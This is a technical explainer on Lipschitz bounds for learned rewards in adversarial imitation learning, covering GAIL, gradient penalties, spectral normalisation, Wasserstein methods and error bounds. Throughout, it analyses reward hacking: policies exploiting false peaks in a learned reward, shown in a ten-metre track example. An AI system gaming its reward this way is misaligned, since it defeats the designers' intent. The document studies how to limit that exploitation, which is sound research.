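# Lipschitz limits on learned rewards in adversarial imitation learning, and whether they protect against reward errors

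## Learned rewards, their errors, and what a Lipschitz bound is

Adversarial imitation learning trains a machine to imitate an expert from recordings, without being given a score for good behaviour. It suits tasks that people can demonstrate but find hard to score, such as driving or handling objects with a robot arm. Two neural networks train together. One chooses actions, and the other learns to tell those actions from the expert's. The second network's output becomes the first one's reward. A reward learned this way is never exactly right, and a learner that maximises it can exploit its errors. Many implementations therefore use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply the reward may change when the situation or the action changes a little. Researchers credit this bound with several benefits, including protection against a wrong reward.

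### States, actions and demonstrations

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a state, for instance the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot. It takes an action, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that picks actions from states. A reward function attaches a number to each state and action, and the return adds those numbers up over time with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

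r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 100. The action value, Q, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to increase a policy's expected return.

In imitation learning, the learner is given no reward and learns instead from demonstrations, which are sequences of states with the actions the expert took in them. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. It takes little compute, but small mistakes lead the policy into states the expert never visited, where its predictions get worse and the errors compound. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), presents adversarial methods as a response to this weakness.

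### Two ways to get a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, but too many functions qualify. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

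Part of the ambiguity is that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy that starts there. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a reward altered in this way can stop producing the right behaviour once the environment's dynamics change. Expert data from a second environment can resolve this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough, under the field's standard assumptions.

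Older methods for inverse reinforcement learning were also slow, since many solved a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether it is necessary to learn the reward when only the behaviour is wanted. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, which is the discounted distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. An algorithm can therefore try to match that distribution directly. Theirs, GAIL, does so with a discriminator, a network D that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

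### One round of GAIL

Below, D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Papers differ on this convention, and Ho and Ermon's original formulas use the opposite one.

A round begins with data collection. The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the states and actions it goes through. Next the discriminator takes a gradient step to increase

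E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E_expert averages over the demonstrations and E_policy over the fresh data. This is the standard loss for a two-class classifier with its sign flipped. It reaches its ceiling of 0 when D separates the two sources perfectly, and a D of 0.5 everywhere gives about −1.39. The best possible discriminator has a simple meaning. Its logit, the raw output before squashing into a probability, equals the logarithm of the expert's occupancy divided by the policy's, as Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the policy does, D is 0.75 there and the logit is about 1.1.

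The algorithm then converts D into a reward for each pair that the policy visited. Two common conversions are −log(1−D), which GAIL uses, and log D. Their sum is the logit of D, which some later methods use as the reward.

| D | −log(1−D) | log D | logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

Ho and Ermon update the policy last. They estimate action values from the new rewards and take a reinforcement learning step, capping its size so that a noisy estimate cannot change the policy much. Their method can also add a bonus for randomness in the policy, but they used it for only one of their nine tasks. The next round then starts with new data, and the discriminator's task becomes slightly harder.

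On the harder simulated-robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. However, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reported that GAIL needed up to 25 million environment steps. Its own method cut that number about tenfold on average by learning off-policy, meaning from stored data of earlier policies as well as the current one.

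GAIL's reward measures the gap between the expert and the current policy, not what the expert wants. When the policy matches the expert exactly, the ideal D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is flat. This is why Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward on its own.

### Where the errors come from

Reward misspecification is any difference between the learned reward and the true reward that changes which behaviour scores best. Scarce demonstrations are one cause, because in a large environment a finite sample leaves out most of the expert's possible states and actions, and a flexible discriminator can memorise the ones it has seen. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) observed this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* when they held out 25 demonstrations from training. Their GAIL discriminator's output climbed towards 1 on the training demonstrations, but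 it scored the held-out ones below 0.5, as if the learner had produced them.

A discriminator may also fit features unrelated to the task. In the same work, simulated robot arms learned from camera images to lift a red block, with 100 human demonstrations. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that played no part in the task, the discriminator achieved perfect accuracy by memorising the 100 starting layouts, and the best score of a strengthened GAIL fell from about 165 to about 30, out of a possible 200. The problem grows as the policy improves, because once the lifting looks right, only the irrelevant features still separate learner from expert. Żołna and colleagues argue that generic regularisation cannot fix this, because the discriminator has to read block positions from the image to judge the lift at all. In a side experiment, reported in an appendix without figures, they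 also tried spectral normalisation, one way to limit a network's slope. It slightly beat plain GAIL but still failed when the extra blocks were present.

Sometimes the true reward lies outside what the model can express. The reward −log(1−D) is never negative, so it cannot represent a task that penalizes every extra step. Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example in which an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while a second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before reaching the goal. With a discriminator trained to convergence on these two, the step from 1 to 2 earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10, and the step backwards earns about zero. At γ = 0.99 the expert's route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, so the learner does better by taking the detour. The reward log D has the opposite problem. It is never positive, so ending an episode early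 can increase the return. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared rewards on tasks of variable length and found that −log(1−D) performed far better than the others. The advantage vanished when they gave the discriminator an explicit end-of-episode state to score, which suggests that much of it had come from the sign of the reward and not from imitation.

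The remaining cause is lack of coverage. The discriminator trains only on states from the expert and states the policy has visited, and the loss does not constrain its output elsewhere. Adversarial training partly corrects the resulting errors. If the policy enters a region where the reward is falsely high, the next batch includes states from that region labeled as the learner's, and the discriminator lowers their reward. This correction stops once the reward is frozen and reused.

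### A false peak

Reward exploitation, which many researchers call reward hacking, means gaining learned reward through errors in that reward, with no matching gain in true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward typically improves true performance up to a point, after which further optimisation often makes it worse.

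A learned reward with a tiny average error can still mislead a policy, because an optimiser seeks out the states where the learned reward is highest. Suppose a robot moves along a track ten metres long, and its position x is the whole state. The true reward is x/10, so the far end is best, with a reward of 1 per step. The learned reward is exact at every whole metre, where there are data, and almost everywhere in between. But between 3.4 and 3.6 metres it rises to a peak of 5 and falls back. The average error over the track is less than 0.05, and no data point reveals it. At γ = 0.99, a policy that parks at 3.5 metres collects a learned return of 500, while parking at the far end gives 100, ignoring travel time. The true returns are 35 and 100.

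### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest K that works is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere. The true reward on the track has a constant of 0.1 per metre, while the learned one has a constant of about 47 per metre because of the spike. For a smooth function, K also bounds the length of the gradient, which for a learned reward is taken over state and action together. The constant depends on the input units (1 per metre is 0.01 per centimetre), so a bound means little unless we know how the inputs are scaled.

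That definition is global. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) uses a local version, which requires only that each point of some chosen region have a neighbourhood in which the inequality holds. The function x² has no global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but between −3 and 3 its constant is 6. On the track, the learned reward has a local constant of 0.1 around every whole metre, so a check made only at the data points would pass it despite the spike. This weakness matters for gradient penalties, which control the slope at sampled points.

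A tall, narrow peak needs steep sides, so a function with limited slope cannot rise far above a nearby point where its value is right. Suppose the learned reward is correct at 3 and 4 metres, where it equals 0.3 and 0.4, and its global constant K is at most 1 per metre. Between those points it can reach no more than 0.85. That is less than the reward of 1 at the far end, so the agent no longer gains by stopping at the spike. This protection depends on K and on the width of the gap in the data. If K exceeds 1.3, a false peak between 3 and 4 metres can again exceed the reward at the far end. If the data have a gap from 2 to 6 metres, the learned reward inside it can reach 2.4 even when K is 1.

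A Lipschitz bound does not rule out reward errors that vary gradually. A learned reward of 1 − x/10 has the same small Lipschitz constant as the true one but sends the robot to the wrong end of the track. The bound also doesn't help with the sign problem in Kostrikov and colleagues' example, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its slopes. It can even introduce an error. Żołna and colleagues gave their robots a reward of 1 for each step with the task solved and 0 otherwise, and a function with a Lipschitz bound can only replace that sudden jump with a gradual change.

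### Three claims about the bound

Papers make three claims for the Lipschitz constraint, often using the word "robust" for all of them. One is that it stabilizes training. Blondé and colleagues argue that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a locally Lipschitz reward to perform well, partly because a network estimating action values has trouble following sharp jumps in reward.

Another is that the finished policy tolerates noise, for example in its sensor readings. *On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) belongs to this line of work. Blondé and colleagues instead define a more robust function as one with a smaller Lipschitz constant, so a theorem about "robustness" in their sense can be correct without implying anything about how a policy behaves with a faulty sensor.

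The false peak illustrates the claim that the bound limits the harm done by a wrong reward. Related work outside imitation learning includes *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which connects the local smoothness of a stand-in reward to reward hacking. This claim is the hardest of the three to test. Most experiments add the constraint, train a policy and report the simulator's own score, but steadier training would raise that score whether or not the reward had become harder to exploit. Separating the two explanations requires a reward whose errors are known or held fixed, and a policy that optimises hard against it.

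## How the bound is imposed on a reward network

Most techniques for limiting a discriminator's slope come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image-generation method from which GAIL takes its two-network design. In a GAN, the discriminator compares real images with those produced by a generator, which plays the role of GAIL's policy. Some techniques keep the slope below a limit at every input, while others only penalize steep slopes at the inputs sampled during training. The difference matters because reward errors often lie where there are no data.

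### Weight clipping

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, needed a Lipschitz bound for a mathematical reason. They wanted to reduce the Wasserstein-1 distance between generated and real images, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A duality theorem gives the same distance as

W = max over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E_real[f] − E_generated[f] ).

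A discriminator, called a critic, approximates f. Without the limit on f, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores. GAIL's classification loss makes sense without this limit, so the bound is optional in imitation learning.

Weight clipping resets any weight that leaves the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of that range after each training step. This limits the network's slope at every input and takes almost no computation. But the limit depends on both the clipping range and the network's shape, so it is hard to set to a chosen value. For example, a discriminator with 23 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output can reach a slope of about 0.31 if every weight is 0.01. If the range is ten times wider, the slope can reach about 310, because the calculation multiplies by the clipping value once for each of the three layers.

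Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint. With a wide clipping range, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, and with a narrow one, the training signal can vanish in deep networks. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues confirmed the problem in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). In their 12-layer critic, the signal grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping values they tried. They also found that clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure in the data.

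### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed to penalise the slope itself. Checking the gradient at every input is impossible, so they add a term to the discriminator's loss that measures it at random points:

loss = classification loss + λ · E[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²].

Here x is a state-action pair, k is the target slope (usually 1) and λ is the penalty's weight (usually 10). For each update, the algorithm draws expert and learner pairs, matches them at random, and picks a random point on the straight line between each matched expert and learner pair. It computes the discriminator's gradient with respect to the input at that point, then adjusts the network's weights to bring the gradient's length closer to k. This adjustment differentiates a gradient, so it needs second derivatives and roughly one more forward and backward pass through the network.

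The penalty discourages the discriminator from exceeding the limit but doesn't prevent it, even at the sampled points. With λ = 10, a slope of 1.1 at every sampled point adds only 0.1 to the loss, so the discriminator will exceed the limit when doing so reduces its classification loss by more than 0.1.

As written, the formula also penalises slopes below k. Gulrajani and colleagues chose this because the best critic for the Wasserstein distance has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the data. That reason does not apply to GAIL's loss, for which the ideal discriminator is flat when the policy matches the expert. A flat discriminator incurs a penalty of 10, compared with a classification loss of only 1.39, so the penalty favours a sloping reward that the data do not support.

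A one-sided version removes this side effect by penalising only the excess:

λ · E[max(0, ‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²].

A one-sided penalty, which applies only when the gradient norm exceeds the limit, is closer to the definition of a Lipschitz bound than a two-sided penalty, which also applies when the norm is below it. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) argues for the one-sided form and reports that it makes training less sensitive to the penalty weight λ. Gulrajani and colleagues had earlier compared the two forms on randomly chosen image networks. The two-sided form did better in 100 trials and the one-sided form in 77, but the difference was not statistically significant. In off-policy imitation, Blondé and colleagues found little difference between them.

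Setting k to 0 gives the zero-centred penalty, λ · E[‖∇D(x)‖²], under which any nonzero slope adds to the loss. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, explain its appeal with a simple example. All the real data are at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0. Under idealised gradient training without the penalty, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the solution forever. The discriminator is steepest when the generator reaches θ = 0, and it pushes the generator away again.

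A penalty with a target of 0 shrinks ψ, which damps the circling. Mescheder and colleagues proved that applying such a penalty to real data alone or generated data alone makes training converge from starting points near the solution. With a target of 1, training does not always converge when the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. Their convergence theorem does not bound the slope. In imitation learning, Blondé and colleagues found that a target of 0 worked poorly unless λ was very small.

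### Where the penalty applies

To justify sampling along lines between real and generated points, Gulrajani and colleagues used a theorem that the optimal Wasserstein critic has a slope of exactly 1 along these lines. The theorem applies only to pairs that the optimal transport plan would match, but the algorithm matches points at random.

Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, noticed that when a generator collapsed to producing a single output, the discriminator often had sharp gradients around some real data points. Their method, DRAGAN, therefore penalises the gradient at copies of the real data with random noise added. They first tried a target gradient norm of 0, but too strong a penalty could make the discriminator score a real point and its noisy copy alike. They then left small gradients unpenalised, and finally chose the two-sided penalty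 because it was easier to optimise. In imitation learning, the real data are the expert's states and actions, so DRAGAN smooths the reward around the demonstrations. Blondé and colleagues added a variant, NAGARD, that samples around the learner's data instead.

In their tests, the two noise-based versions behaved almost identically. The noise had a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of about 3.2), while the observations were clipped to between −5 and 5, so the noisy copies of expert and learner data covered largely the same region. Sampling on lines between expert and learner data is more selective. The lines get shorter as the policy approaches the expert, which concentrates the penalty on the remaining gap between them.

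Blondé and colleagues also measured whether the limit held at the states and actions of the policy being trained. Their score, exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²), is 1 if the slope is within the limit and 0.37 if it exceeds the limit by 1. Sampling on lines kept the score near 1. The noise-based penalties gave between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task, and without a penalty the score was close to 0. But these measurements cover only the states and actions that the current policy visits, and a different policy trained later on the same reward may visit others.

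Whether the penalty removes the false peak on the ten-metre track depends on where it is sampled. If it applies to the slope of that learned reward at points spread evenly over the track, the peak, which has a slope of about 47 and takes up 2% of the length, adds about 420 to the loss, and training would quickly flatten it. But suppose the robot can also move sideways, and the same peak is half a metre to one side while all expert and learner data stay on the centre line. Every line between two data points then also stays on the centre line, so a penalty sampled along those lines never reaches the peak and does nothing to flatten it.

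Real state spaces have many such directions. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that the gradient penalty leaves significant parts of the input space unexamined. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard methods failed to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in image-generation experiments, while its own method, based on optimal transport theory, enforced it effectively.

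### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, act on the weights, so their bound does not depend on samples. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies a fixed function to each number. The most that W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, σ(W), which equals its largest singular value. Common choices for the fixed function, such as ReLU and tanh, never stretch distances. The slope of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms:

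Lipschitz constant ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_L).

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value, σ(W), so that every matrix has a spectral norm of 1. If the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is, the slope of the whole network is then at most 1 at every input. Multiplying the output by a positive constant k changes this bound to k.

Computing σ(W) exactly at every step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration. It keeps a running guess of the direction that W stretches most and improves it by multiplying it by W and its transpose. One step per update is enough because the weights change only slightly each time, as the survey *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) explains. The bound is approximate, since σ(W) is only estimated. Miyato and colleagues measured layer norms between about 1 and 1.05 during training, and three layers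 at 1.05 would allow a slope of 1.16. On small images, training took 10 to 20% longer than with a simpler normalisation of the weights, but was significantly faster than with the gradient penalty.

The product of the layers' norms can be much higher than the network's true slope. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both numbers end up unchanged, so the true slope is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. Normalisation divides each layer by its norm of 2, which reduces the slope to 0.25. A network under this constraint may therefore be flatter than the nominal limit requires, and a flatter discriminator may fail to represent real differences between expert and learner.

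### Penalising the worst nearby change

Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, took their method from research on classifiers that small input changes can fool. For each expert or learner pair (s, a) in a batch, they look for the small change δ to the state that alters the discriminator's output most:

δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r that maximises |D(s + δ, a) − D(s, a)|.

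An exact search would take too long, so the method uses a fixed number of steps of projected gradient ascent. Each step moves δ in the direction that increases the difference, then pulls it back inside the radius r if it has left. The average difference found is multiplied by a weight and added to the discriminator's loss. The method leaves the action unchanged because it was designed to make policies tolerate sensor noise.

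A gradient penalty measures the slope at a single point, while this search can detect a steep rise anywhere within distance r of that point. The search can still miss a narrow peak within that distance if the surrounding slope does not lead towards it. Like the gradient penalty, it acts only near sampled data, in this case within distance r. It sets no explicit maximum slope, since every change in output adds to the loss and the resulting steepness depends on both r and the weight. Each search step requires another forward and backward pass, so computation increases with the number of steps.

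### From the discriminator's slope to the reward's

All these techniques act on the discriminator, but the policy maximises a reward computed from it. For GAIL's reward, −log(1−D), the chain rule gives

‖∇reward‖ = ‖∇D‖ / (1 − D).

If D has slope at most k, the reward's slope can be as high as k/(1−D), which grows without limit as D approaches 1.

If the limit applies instead to the logit, z, a logit with slope at most k gives a reward with slope at most k everywhere. Since D = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same reward equals log(1 + e^z), a function called softplus. Its derivative with respect to z is D, which is always below 1.

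| D | −log(1−D), slope of D ≤ k | −log(1−D), slope of logit ≤ k | log D, slope of D ≤ k | log D, slope of logit ≤ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1k | 0.10k | 10k | 0.90k |
| 0.50 | 2k | 0.50k | 2k | 0.50k |
| 0.90 | 10k | 0.90k | 1.1k | 0.10k |
| 0.99 | 100k | 0.99k | 1.0k | 0.01k |

Blondé and colleagues penalise D itself and argue that, despite this problem, −log(1−D) stays smooth enough in practice. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so D is near 0 on the learner's data and the reward's slope is at most about k. As the policy improves, D rises towards 0.5 and the limit loosens to about 2k. The reward log D has the opposite pattern, with no effective limit early in training, and they suggest this is one reason it did poorly in their tests.

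Their argument covers typical values of D on the learner's data. It is weaker against reward exploitation, because a policy that exploits errors seeks out places where D is wrongly high, and the limit is loosest there. Suppose D is correctly 0.5 at some data point, so the reward is 0.69, and k is 1. At a distance of 0.49, D can be as high as 0.99 and the reward 4.61. If the slope limit of 1 applies to the logit instead, the reward at that distance can be at most 0.97.

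Implementations penalise different quantities. The formulas of Blondé and colleagues and of Memarian and colleagues penalise the slope of the discriminator's output D, which lies between 0 and 1. A GAIL discriminator published by Google Research has no final sigmoid, so its gradient penalty acts on the logit, with the same target of 1 and weight of 10. Spectral normalisation also bounds the logit. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, a logit slope of 1 means a slope of at most 0.25 in D. Two papers can therefore report identical penalty settings while allowing rewards of very different steepness. The Google Research code also offers the exponential of the logit z, which estimates the ratio of expert to learner occupancy. If the logit's slope is at most k, using this exponential as the reward would allow a slope of up to k·e^z, which again has no upper limit.

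### Units, norms and the number of features

A slope limit depends on the input units, so rescaling the features changes how strict it is. Suppose a robot's joint angle typically varies by 0.5 radians and its joint speed by 10 radians per second. With a limit of 1 on the raw numbers, a typical change in angle can alter the output by up to 0.5, and a typical change in speed can alter it by up to 10. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes both maximums 1. In raw units, the limit is then 2 per radian for the angle and 0.1 per radian per second for the speed. If the standard deviations are running estimates, the limit in raw units drifts during training. Blondé and colleagues normalise the states for the policy and the value network but not for the discriminator, where normalisation mostly hurt performance. Their target of 1 therefore treats a radian and a radian per second as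 equal distances.

The same k is also a much looser restriction when states have many more features. If features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, two random states with N features lie about √(2N) apart. That is 4.7 for the simulated one-legged hopper in Blondé and colleagues' tests, which has 11 state features, and 27 for the humanoid, which has 376. With a logit slope of 1, the logit can differ by 27 between two typical humanoid states, which is enough to label one as expert and the other as learner with near certainty.

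Memarian and colleagues' algorithm can measure the perturbation δ by its Euclidean length or by the size of its largest component. Under the second measure, a perturbation of size r can change every feature by r at once, which for the humanoid is a Euclidean distance of about 19r. A function with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 can then change by up to about 19r.

The scale of the reward is just as arbitrary. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 10 but doesn't change how it ranks policies. So for reward errors, the bound K matters only relative to the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour.

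### Limiting the reward's height

Reward clipping replaces any reward above a ceiling C with C, and any reward below −C with −C. It limits the size of the reward, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits its slope. Clipping can also be a side effect of avoiding numerical errors. Blondé and colleagues add a small number ε inside the logarithm so that its argument is never zero, which limits −log(1−D) to −log ε, or about 18.4 when ε = 10⁻⁸.

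Clipping the reward to [−C, C] bounds it at every input and takes almost no computation. It limits the discounted return from any exploit to C/(1−γ) and, unlike a slope limit, can preserve a sudden jump in the true reward. But a clipped reward can still jump from −C to C over an arbitrarily small distance. On the track, clipping at 1 lowers the false peak from 5 to 1, the same reward as at the far end. A robot that starts at the near end reaches the peak sooner, so it still gets a higher return by stopping there.

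A slope limit of K lets the reward grow with distance from the data, up to r₀ + K·d at distance d from a point where the reward is correctly r₀. If the reward is also clipped at C, its ceiling is the smaller of r₀ + K·d and C, so the slope limit is the tighter bound near accurate data, and clipping is tighter farther away. On the track with the four-metre data gap and K = 1, clipping at 1 lowers the highest possible false peak from 2.4 to 1, which equals the reward at the far end.

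## Theory: how much a wrong reward can cost

Slope limits and clipping constrain the learned reward, but their value as protection depends on how much true return a policy loses by training on that reward. Theoretical estimates of this loss use either the distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's or the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Both include a Lipschitz constant, though not always that of the learned reward.

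### A game against the worst reward

The learner does not know the true reward, so a cautious designer fixes a class of rewards that might be the true one and prepares for the worst of them. The learner picks a policy π, and an adversary then picks the reward in the class that makes π look worst compared with the expert. The learner tries to minimise

max over r in the class of ( J_r(expert) − J_r(π) ),

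where J_r(π) is the expected return of π under the reward r. If the true reward belongs to the class, the learner's real shortfall cannot exceed this maximum. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator plays the adversary.

A larger class of rewards is more likely to contain the true one, which the guarantee requires, but it also forces the learner to copy the expert more closely. Suppose the expert parks at 6 metres on the ten-metre track, and the class contains both x/10 and −x/10. With γ = 0.99, a learner that parks at 9 metres beats the expert by 30 under the first reward and trails by 30 under the second. A cautious learner therefore parks at 6 metres too, even if the true reward is x/10 and it could have done better.

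### From the worst reward to a distance

Let ρ_π be the occupancy measure of π, scaled so that it sums to 1. The return is then the average reward under ρ_π, divided by 1 − γ:

J_r(π) = E_ρπ[r] / (1 − γ).

Now suppose that r has Lipschitz constant L, and take any plan for moving the learner's distribution onto the expert's. The plan pairs each bit of learner probability at a point x with a bit of expert probability at a point y. For each such pair, r(y) − r(x) is at most L times the distance between x and y. Averaging over the plan, the expert's mean reward exceeds the learner's by at most L times the average distance moved. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, whose average distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁. Therefore

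J_r(expert) − J_r(π) ≤ L · W₁(ρ_expert, ρ_π) / (1 − γ).

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the theorem behind Wasserstein GANs, shows that some reward with Lipschitz constant L reaches this bound, so no smaller bound can hold for all such rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same theorem to an agent that must learn how its environment works, and bounds the lost reward by L times a sum of Wasserstein distances, one per time step.

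On the track, the true reward x/10 has L = 0.1 per metre. If the expert parks at 10 metres and the learner at 3.5, W₁ is 6.5 metres (ignoring travel), and the bound is 0.1 × 6.5 / 0.01 = 65. The true returns are 100 and 35, which differ by 65, so the bound is exact here. If the learner parks at 9.9 metres, the bound falls to 1.

The result is much weaker if the class contains every reward between 0 and 1, smooth or not. The adversary can then assign a reward of 1 at exactly 10 metres and 0 everywhere else, so a learner at 9.9 metres faces the same possible loss of 100 as one at 3.5 metres. Getting closer to 10 metres reduces the possible loss only if the true reward is assumed to be smooth.

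The bound depends on the true reward's Lipschitz constant, L, and not on the learned reward's. The slope limit on the critic is there so that the critic's score gap measures W₁. A critic that satisfies the limit but isn't the optimal function underestimates W₁, which makes the policy look safer than it is. The guarantee also covers only policies whose W₁ distance from the expert is small. If a new policy is trained on a frozen critic, the argument does not show that it will stay close to the expert.

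### Two algorithms built on the distance

Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, play the game directly. One network r serves as both critic and reward. Each round raises r on expert samples and lowers it on learner samples, then takes a policy step that also rewards randomness. They replace the hard slope limit with a penalty. For a learner sample x and an expert sample y at distance d, it equals

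max(0, r(y) − r(x) − d)² / (4η),

where a small η makes the penalty strict. With just one sample of each kind, the best critic sets the reward gap to d + 2η. At a distance of 1 and η = 0.1, the gap is 1.2 instead of the permitted 1.

This penalty compares only learner samples with expert samples, so a narrow peak between the samples adds nothing to it. It therefore gives even less protection there than a gradient penalty, which is at least computed at points along the lines connecting the samples. *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration* (2020) uses the same adversarial objective, but with weight clipping or a gradient penalty instead.

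Xiao and colleagues' method came close to expert performance on nine simulated control tasks with a single demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations. They also plotted both methods' rewards for a simulated humanoid on a two-dimensional slice of its states and actions. Their reward rose smoothly towards the expert's data, while GAIL's was nearly constant across most of the slice at 25 demonstrations.

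From this they conclude that their learned reward remains valid after training, but the objective does not guarantee this. When the learner matches the expert exactly, every reward gives both the same average, so all 1-Lipschitz functions, including constant ones, are equally good critics. The shape of the learned reward at that point depends on the course of training.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses no critic. It works directly with the transport plan, which matches the learner's steps to the expert's states and actions. The best plan depends on the whole episode, but the learner needs a reward at each step. The method therefore matches each new step to the nearest expert state-action pairs that are not yet fully matched. Suppose the expert visited positions 1 and 4, and the learner visits 2 and then 1. The greedy rule matches the learner's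 first position to 1, which leaves only 4 for the second, and the average distance is 2. The best plan averages 1. The greedy plan's average distance is never lower than the best plan's, so it is an upper bound on W₁, and in the paper's experiments it stayed close to the true value.

The reward for a step with transport cost c is

5 · exp(−5Tc / √N),

where T is the episode length and N the number of state and action features. This formula limits the slope at every input, because a step's cost can change by at most 1/T per unit of distance. The reward's slope is therefore at most 25/√N, or about 1.3 for the humanoid with its 393 features. The reward also cannot have a false peak far from all the demonstrations, since it shrinks as the distance to them grows.

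With one demonstration, the humanoid ran and scored over 7,000 on average. Earlier work had counted a score of 5,000 as success, which is roughly what the humanoid gets for standing. The final score was higher than that of Kostrikov and colleagues' adversarial method on four of six tasks, similar on one and lower on Reacher.

Two of their ablations are relevant to reward errors. In one, holes had unlimited capacity, so the reward measured only the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. A policy could then earn full reward by staying near a single demonstrated state, and performance dropped significantly on three tasks. In the other, they stopped dividing each feature by its standard deviation before measuring distance, and performance dropped significantly on every task except the hopper. L and W₁, like the slope limit, depend on how distance is measured.

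### Errors away from the data

The second approach compares the rewards themselves. Call the learned reward r̂, with constant L̂, and the true reward r*, with constant L*. Suppose they differ by at most ε at every data point. For a state-action pair x at distance d from the nearest data point x₀, the error splits into three parts:

|r̂(x) − r*(x)| ≤ |r̂(x) − r̂(x₀)| + |r̂(x₀) − r*(x₀)| + |r*(x₀) − r*(x)|.

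The first part is at most L̂d, the second at most ε and the third at most L*d, so

|r̂(x) − r*(x)| ≤ ε + (L̂ + L*)d.

With ε = 0.1, L* = 1 and d = 0.5, the bound is 1.1 when L̂ = 1 and 25.6 when L̂ = 50. This is the clearest theoretical argument for limiting the learned reward's slope, because this bound, unlike the Wasserstein bound, depends directly on L̂.

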